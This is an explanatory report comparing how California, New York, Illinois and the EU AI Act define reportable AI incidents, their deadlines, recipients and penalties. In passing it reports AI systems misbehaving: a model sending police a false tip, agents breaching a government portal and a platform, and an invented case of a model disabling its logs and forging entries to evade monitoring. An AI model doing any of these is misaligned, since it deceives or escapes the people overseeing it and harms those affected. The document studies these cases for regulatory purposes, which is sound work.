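# What Counts as a Reportable AI Incident: Frontier-Risk Laws and Rights-Based Rules Compared

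## What an incident-reporting duty does and which AI laws contain one

An incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. Airlines, railways, nuclear plants and drug makers already have such duties. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) are only now becoming subject to them, and the laws differ on what counts as an incident. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", which centre on deaths, catastrophes and models that deceive their developers. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights. These definitions determine which AI harms a government learns about from the companies involved. It has to learn of the rest from newspapers and lawsuits, if it learns of them at all.

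### Why governments make companies report

A company often has facts about its own accidents that outsiders cannot get. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small example. In July 2026, a model that the AI developer Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, so the police had the tip for more than two months without being told that software wrote it.

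People outside the company sometimes know about an incident too. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied accident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, and they expect knowledge of AI failures to be spread across the supply chain. In one of their examples, collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, an estimated 91% of cases reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and extra detail on another 7%. The same is probably true of AI, since an employer who buys a hiring tool may notice problems that its maker doesn't.

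Authorities also want to learn of incidents while they can still act. The California legislature wrote in its law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. New York's legislature reused the sentence but kept only the reference to monitoring.

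Reports can also reveal patterns across companies. Each company knows its own mishaps, but an office that collects reports from all of them can notice that the same safeguard keeps failing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the European duty as an early warning system for this purpose. Hoefer adds that a body of reports would show which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm, which is useful when regulators have limited staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, starts from the point that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. It argues that reports can show existing regulators which AI risks they already have the power to address, and can show lawmakers which risks nobody has the power to address.

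The Commission's draft also lists accountability as an aim, which conflicts with the aim of learning from accidents. Wei and Heim found that systems built to do both are rare in practice because the two goals call for opposite designs. Engineers will not volunteer an honest account to an agency that may fine their employer for it. Hoefer makes the same point about lawsuits, since a candid report gives a plaintiff the evidence they need by setting out what failed and when the company knew. Aviation deals with the problem partly by having several reporting channels, and the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The AI laws mostly have one compulsory channel for each kind of company.

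### The laws that contain a duty

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no federal law in the United States clearly requires AI companies to report when their models break out of the limits set for them. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. The practices that three federal agencies published the same month are voluntary, so the binding American duties come from the states.

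California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on the other two.

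The European Union's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. The first applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, which are systems for uses the Act treats as dangerous to health, safety or rights. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The second applies to companies that supply general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. This second duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

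| Law | Reporting duty applies from | Who must report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers: anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Providers of those models |
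| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper; the underlying high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of those systems |

Article 73 of the AI Act, in the last row, contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems and took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73 itself. The duty to report therefore exists, but the rules that would tell a company whether it supplies a high-risk system do not yet apply, so it is unclear whom the duty binds in the meantime. The Commission's final guidance, which might have clarified this, was due in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The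 AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the postponement, lists it as still unpublished.

Under the same regulation, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their makers significantly change the design after those dates. A hiring tool that went on sale in 2026 and stays roughly the same could remain outside the Act permanently, unless it is meant for public authorities, whose systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

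Other laws also impose reporting duties. Wei and Heim note that a Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government, which is an entirely different kind of trigger.

### The five working parts

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems along seven dimensions, including whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous. Five parts of a reporting duty are enough to compare statutes: the trigger (the condition that makes an event reportable), who must report, the deadline, who receives the report, and how the recipient uses it.

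The three state laws put the duty on every frontier developer, whatever its size. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In Europe, *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) puts the main duty on the provider, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider's reporting deadline can run from when the deployer, the organization using the system, learns of the incident. A deployer might be an employer, a bank or a police force.

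Reporting deadlines differ among the laws. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of laws protecting individuals. For general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to report without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline.

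The date the count starts matters as much as the number of days. Each of these fixed limits runs from the day someone learns of the incident, not the day it happens. If the false tip in Philadelphia had been reportable, a 15-day limit would have started in late September, about two months after the police received it. The "reasonable belief" wording addresses a different source of delay, companies that want to finish their own inquiries before telling anyone. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that it had done this after one of its agents breached an Australian government statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox.

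Incident-reporting rules name who receives the reports. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sends them to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. European reports on high-risk systems go to the market surveillance authority, a product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. If the incident involves fundamental rights, that authority must notify the national bodies that protect those rights. Reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

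The laws differ most in what happens after a report is filed. A European report starts a product-safety case, while an American one serves more to inform the government. In the three states, the agency must review a developer's report and may share it with other parts of government. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reporting sections of these acts do not require the developer to investigate or repair anything. Under Article 73, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence before informing the authorities. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

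Under these laws, an event outside the definition of a reportable incident has no deadline, goes to no office and leads to no corrective action. The company is the first to apply that definition, usually without anyone outside knowing there was a judgement to make. The states also let members of the public file reports, but the form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the same definition limits these reports. If California's first yearly summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing went wrong or whether everything that went wrong fell outside the definition.

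A wide trigger also has drawbacks, because it means more reports to write and read. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Oddly, the state has arranged little review of its choice. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois leave more room for revision, because their yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

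### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Terms that belong to neither family of law make the triggers easier to compare. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a set of non-binding terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Wei and Heim observed in 2025 that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged.

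The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or chain of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

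A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm a law is concerned with but did not. Usage varies, which causes confusion because the same harmless event can be a near miss in one vocabulary and a full incident in another. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for a flaw in a system before anything has happened, whereas the OECD classes an event that harms nobody as a hazard at most. The voluntary American federal guidance, as Hoefer describes it, bases its definitions on control instead of harm. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions and compromises its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" stops short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

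In one invented case, a developer discovers that its newest model, while doing routine work inside the company, has been switching off the software that records its actions and filling the gap with false entries. Engineers catch it within a week, nobody is hurt, and no data leaves the company. In a second invented case, a firm sells a hiring tool to several hundred employers, and after an update the tool starts marking down applicants who have taken long breaks from work to care for children. Over six months it wrongly rejects thousands of people, most of them women, and none of them can tell from the rejection letter that anything unusual has happened. A government might reasonably want to hear about the first case because of what a more capable model could do, and about the second because the tool has already harmed people. Should the law treat both as reportable incidents, and can one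 definition, or one office, handle both?

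## What counts as a critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois

Of the two invented cases, the model that switched off its own logs and filled the gap with false entries is probably a critical safety incident under all three state laws. The hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of people is not one, and would not be even if it had rejected a million. California wrote the definition in 2025, and New York and Illinois copied it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the three definitions identical, and a comparison of the statutory texts supports this.

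An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of these descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

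A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards.

### One injury can be enough

An incident can be reportable without being a mass disaster. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion belong to the definition of catastrophic risk. They don't appear in the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, where a single bodily injury is enough. If a thief used stolen weights to take over a delivery robot and the robot broke a pedestrian's wrist, the developer would have to report it. The injury probably need not be serious, because the legislators wrote "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk but only "bodily injury" in these two categories. The deception category requires no injury.

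The categories for stolen weights and loss of control do require a link between the event and the injury. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and uses them in November to sabotage a factory, injuring a worker. The theft does not become a critical safety incident until the injury in November. The time limit for reporting starts only when the developer learns of the connection, so the state could go eight months without hearing that criminals had a frontier model.

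None of the three acts defines "loss of control". The phrase might mean a model that has copied itself to computers nobody can shut down, or it might also include an agent that keeps running for ten minutes after being told to stop. The acts' definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model that evades "its frontier developer or user", but their loss-of-control category doesn't specify whose control matters. A developer that reads the phrase narrowly will report less than one that reads it broadly, and no regulator or court has yet publicly chosen between the two readings.

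California's SB 53 also has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower provisions. In the text of the act that AGORA reproduces, this definition covers foundation models generally, including those below the computing threshold, and counts stolen weights that lead only to property damage or loss. It helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, namely those whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen what the company must report. If stolen weights led to $10 million of damage and no injuries, the event would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower definition but not under the reporting definition.

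### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk, in all three acts, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind. To be large enough, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

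- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight requirement can exclude even a deadly cyberattack. Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to attack a hospital network, approving each step, and 60 patients die. Going by the wording, this is not a catastrophic risk that came true, because a human supervised the model throughout the cyberattack, and the model did not help with one of the listed weapons or escape anyone's control. It does not fit the other categories either, since nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

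The acts exclude risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so even a billion-dollar fall does not count as a catastrophe.

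The act is less clear about how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". Suppose terrorists release a pathogen that a frontier model helped them make, and 12 people die. The danger was of more than 50 deaths, and it partly came true. A cautious developer would report this, but a reluctant one could argue that the risk has not materialised because the act describes a disaster with more than 50 victims. Arnold and Llerena seem to adopt the second reading, since they say the categories require harm ranging from bodily injury up to the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

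The people who worked on the California bill may have intended a broader definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, gives an example of a critical incident that calls for immediate notice to the police, in which a developer detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. But the enacted text requires harm, and an unused weapon has not harmed anyone. The committee's example therefore appears to fall outside the definition unless the model also deceived its developer.

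### Deceiving the developer

The deception category is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm. The invented logging case meets most of its conditions. The model wrote false entries, a deceptive technique, and aimed them at its developer's monitoring. It did this during routine work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The case falls into the category only if the episode also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

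The acts set no baseline for the increase in risk that the last condition requires. It could be the developer's estimate the day before, the previous model, or a world without the model. A developer could reasonably argue that a model able to hide its actions is more likely to evade control, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. It could also argue that its engineers caught the problem within a week and that the risk of 50 deaths is no higher than before. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. They also object that a developer must work out what an incident implies about risk before it knows whether to report, even though reports are supposed to supply the information for that judgement.

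The word "deceptive" is also a problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that whether an AI agent's behavior is deceptive may depend on its intentions and on whether it tried to conceal anything. An agent that openly breaks through a restriction because that is the quickest way to finish a task may not have deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem in discussing the OpenAI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, which they think the laws arguably do not cover.

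For deception to count, the model must deceive its developer. If a bank runs a frontier model as an agent and the agent hides its transactions from the bank's auditors, it has deceived the developer's customer, and the developer's controls may be untouched. The same behaviour might be reportable if it happened inside the developer's offices.

The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately set up situations that tempt models to deceive them. Requiring a report every time a model did so would overwhelm the agency with test results and perhaps discourage testing. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it doesn't apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of, say, its chemistry knowledge.

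### What no category reaches

The acts have no category for discrimination. The hiring tool in the second invented case injured nobody physically, did not escape control and did not deceive its maker, so the case is not a critical safety incident. Its maker is probably not a frontier developer either, but the case still would not count if one of the largest AI companies had built the tool on its newest model and sold it directly.

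Most privacy breaches also fall outside the definition. If a software fault exposed the private conversations of 50 million chatbot users, the developer would have no duty to report it as a critical safety incident. The acts count intangible property, so data that an autonomous model stole might contribute to a $1 billion loss. An ordinary leak could not, whatever its cost, because it involves none of the listed conduct. The definition also does not cover lost jobs, refused loans, false accusations or emotional distress, unless a court read "bodily injury" very broadly.

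A death caused by a frontier model's output may not count as a critical safety incident. The categories combine a type of harm with a particular way of causing it, such as tampering with the model's weights or losing control of the model, and they don't include ordinary error. If a model recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and a patient dies after taking it, nobody has tampered with the weights, and a model that answers a question badly is not obviously out of control.

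The state may also learn of some dangers from summaries that each act requires large frontier developers to send it. These cover the developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A theft or a near miss might appear in a summary, but the summaries describe assessments rather than events. They also concern the same catastrophic risks, so they do not cover the rejected job applicants.

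### How California's definition narrowed

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have penalized developers if a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk to public safety, according to the September committee analysis. Governor Newsom's veto message called for rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The EU AI Act sorts systems by roughly those criteria, but SB 53 still does not.

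Early drafts of SB 53 would have produced many more reports than the enacted law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as it stood on 8 July.

| Point | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen, altered or wrongly accessed weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
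| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without evidence of greater risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Victims in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Form of a catastrophe | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts the attack or assists in it | Model acts with no meaningful human oversight |

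One change widened the definition of catastrophe by halving the number of victims required. The other changes all made fewer events reportable. Under the July draft, the theft in March would have been reportable in March, and the supervised attack on the hospital network would have involved a listed capability, although its 60 deaths would have fallen below the old threshold. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters for fraud, because the developer of a model that stole $2 billion by taking $2,000 from each of a million people could now argue that this was a million incidents.

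The July wording was also easier to apply, because a security team can usually tell whether somebody has copied a file of weights. The enacted wording keeps some of that clarity, since a company can generally find out whether a person got hurt, but it applies only after the injury has happened.

The committee wrote in its September analysis that the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes included limiting some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm", cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended further. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that industry pressure weakened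 the law, but it doesn't establish which opponent asked for the requirement of injury. In their joint letter, as the committee printed it, the last three groups concentrated instead on getting more flexible time to investigate incidents, at least 60 days to correct violations, and smaller fines.

Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047, and argued that a common legal standard would stop companies from cutting back on safety reporting to compete.

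The drafters had a principled reason to focus on catastrophe. The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. Applying this test to the listed kinds of conduct, the committee reasoned that a search engine might point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide the same person through making a new one. Biased hiring decisions fit this test poorly because they are much older than frontier models.

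But the same analysis lists bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI has already caused, and loss of human control among the "less-established risks" that experts still dispute. The law therefore requires reports on the harms for which the committee had less evidence. That is defensible if the purpose is to gather evidence about them, but a definition that, outside the deception category, covers only harm that has already happened fits that purpose less well. The committee said reporting should let people identify and mitigate potential harms before they become catastrophes, and the September amendments made that less likely.

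### New York's change of definition

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises it. A "safety incident" was either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm:

- a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested;
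- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Critical harm was at least as severe as California's catastrophe. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as weapons or autonomous crime. The difference was that an incident could qualify on evidence of a greater chance of such harm. Stolen weights in the hands of a criminal group would very likely have qualified even if nobody was injured. The logging case would probably have qualified as a failure of controls, without anyone having to establish whether the model was deceptive. A developer would still have had to judge whether the event increased the risk, so this test was more complicated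 than the one in California's July draft, which counted any theft.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can sign a bill in return for a second bill containing agreed changes. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its text with California's law. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's text and kept several of New York's provisions.

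The legislators were most successful on the deadline. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor's proposal gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. Lawmakers restored the 72-hour limit and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. They did not keep their definition of an incident, because the bill that carried the changes, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, repealed the original article and inserted California's four categories. New York companies must therefore report faster than Californian ones, but about fewer events than the legislature first intended.

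Hochul presented the result as a strong national standard and protection that the federal government was failing to provide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom's signing statement had similarly described California's law as a blueprint for other states. Other states have since followed its definition of an incident.

Illinois adopted the categories without a comparable public fight over their wording. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state had a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks while AI brought benefits in medicine and science. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, told reporters that government had built safeguards in response to cars, electricity and air travel. Neither argument justifies usually requiring a report only after an injury. Illinois lawmakers'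 main addition was a requirement for independent audits.

### How a company reports, and what follows

The procedures differ more than the definitions do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary time limit | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
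| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

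If an incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This authority need not be the office that receives ordinary reports. The California committee understood that the developer must also report to that office within the usual 15 days.

The 24-hour limit applies only if there has been a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns that thieves plan to use its stolen weights in an attack tomorrow. If nobody has been hurt yet and the model has not deceived the developer, the event does not meet the definition, so the limit does not apply. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but these sections would not require them to.

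An ordinary report can be very short. Each state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not cover how the developer discovered the problem, whether the danger has passed or what the company has done about it. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports this thin would leave most of the important questions about a serious incident unanswered.

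The agencies must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. New York's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), does not. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, but California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

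California's legislature justified the exemption from public-records law by finding that making a report public might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. California and Illinois let officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion and need not weigh those risks, though it must consider informing the attorney general.

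The public will see the system mainly through the yearly summaries. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the register entry for California's summary, lists the legislature as the recipient. The Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because only a few companies train models at this scale, it may also be difficult to say much about an anonymised incident without identifying the company.

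The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in yearly revenue that hid an incident would break the law in all three states but face none of these fines. Only the attorney general can seek them. New York's act and the engrossed Illinois bill, the source for the Illinois amounts, both state that they give private citizens no right to sue. New York's original RAISE Act allowed much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the September committee analysis.

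A federal standard could eventually replace the state procedure. California and New York allow their agencies to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard instead would break state law if it failed to meet that standard, even if the standard were voluntary guidance for everyone else. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal scheme that also included independent audits.

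New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. This power could matter more than any of the differences above. The office could use it to demand fuller reports. It might also try to require notice of thefts or control failures that hurt nobody, which would restore part of what the legislature dropped in 2026. A developer could object that the office was rewriting a definition that lawmakers had deliberately changed.

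## What counts as a serious incident in the European Union

The invented hiring tool that marked down people who had taken time off to care for children falls outside the American definition, but it is close to the centre of the European one. Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists four outcomes. A serious incident is any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that brings about at least one of them, whether directly or indirectly:

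1. someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
3. the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike the American categories, the European definition puts few conditions on how the harm came about. If an AI system recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and the patient dies, the death counts as a serious incident even if the system did not escape control or deceive its developer. Other parts of the Act limit the duty to report to providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models.

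Companies have complained that the definition is hard to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. The European Commission set out its reading in its September 2025 draft guidance, which covers only high-risk systems. The Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025, but more than a year later the Commission has not published a final version. Parts of the draft are unfinished. For example, it has empty square brackets where an example of a reportable incident with a medical device should be. Even final guidance would not bind the courts, so a judge could read the definition differently.

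### How severe the harm must be

Three of the four outcomes include the word "serious". The Commission draws on its medical device guidance to define serious harm to health. It counts any condition that puts a person in hospital and any impairment of a bodily function, even a temporary one, so a broken wrist would probably qualify. It also counts a serious psychological disease, defined as one that prevents significant everyday activities. The American categories for stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, which probably excludes mental illness.

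The two sides differ much more on property. The American acts treat a property loss as catastrophic only above $1 billion. In the Commission's draft, damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. If an AI system wrecked a single €30,000 van, the damage could meet that test.

The infrastructure outcome is harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. A fault that blacked out a city for two days would not count under this outcome if engineers restored the supply and nothing was permanently lost, although any deaths would count under the first outcome. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct and damage that disables a power substation that would take years to replace. A provider that cannot yet tell whether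 a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report.

### What has to go wrong

The Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. It advises companies not to draw a strict line between the two. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

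These descriptions fit a tool that malfunctions better than one that discriminates while working as designed. Suppose a provider builds a hiring tool to prefer applicants with unbroken careers because its customers asked for one. The tool rejects far more women than men, but it works as planned, so the provider could argue that there was no incident. The Commission's own examples suggest otherwise. In one, a risk-scoring tool infers hereditary conditions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their insurance premiums, apparently as designed. The Commission needs to settle this point in the final guidance, because discrimination can result from a design choice as easily as from a fault.

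The incident must also lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". The Commission applies a "but for" test, under which a malfunction caused the harm if, without it, the harm would not have happened in the same form, or probably would not have. The malfunction can still be the cause if a human makes a decision between it and the harm. If a tool discards the CVs of highly qualified women and the employer considers only the remaining applicants, the tool has indirectly caused the rejections. The same applies when a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. Without this rule, the definition would miss most violations of rights, since an employer, a bank or an official usually makes the final decision.

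The Commission would exclude harm that results from a user's own unexpected errors or from a use the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, but harm from foreseeable misuse still counts.

### Several systems and several causes

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. They point to German fuel prices, which rose when sellers' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other, although nobody had agreed to raise them. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the value of shares fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Both could have happened without any single system failing. They want the guidance to account for unexpected behaviour that arises when several systems interact,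 and for harm that builds up over many occurrences.

The objection is sound, but these examples don't support it well. The Act does not list setting fuel prices or trading shares as high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not cover them under any theory of causation. But the same problem can arise in uses the Act does list. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever either of two scoring tools flags the applicant, and both tools wrongly flag people from one neighbourhood. If either tool had worked properly, the other would still have led to the refusal. On a strict "but for" test, neither tool caused the harm, so neither provider would have to report it. A court would probably avoid such an odd result, but a provider with a few days to decide has an incentive to prefer the strict reading.

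The complaint about single occurrences is only partly fair, because one of the Commission's examples of a rights violation is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds, which is a pattern of many separate errors. The draft doesn't specify when a provider becomes aware of such a pattern. The invented hiring tool rejected people for six months, and perhaps no single day's results looked unusual, so it is hard to say when the time limit for reporting would start.

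### Which rights laws count

The third outcome, the rights limb, covers only breaches of obligations in EU laws intended to protect fundamental rights. The Commission takes these to be the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. An AI system can affect one of these rights without causing a serious incident. For example, a hiring tool that fairly rejects an unqualified applicant affects that person's chance of working in a chosen occupation, and a police camera affects privacy even where the law permits it, but neither involves the required breach.

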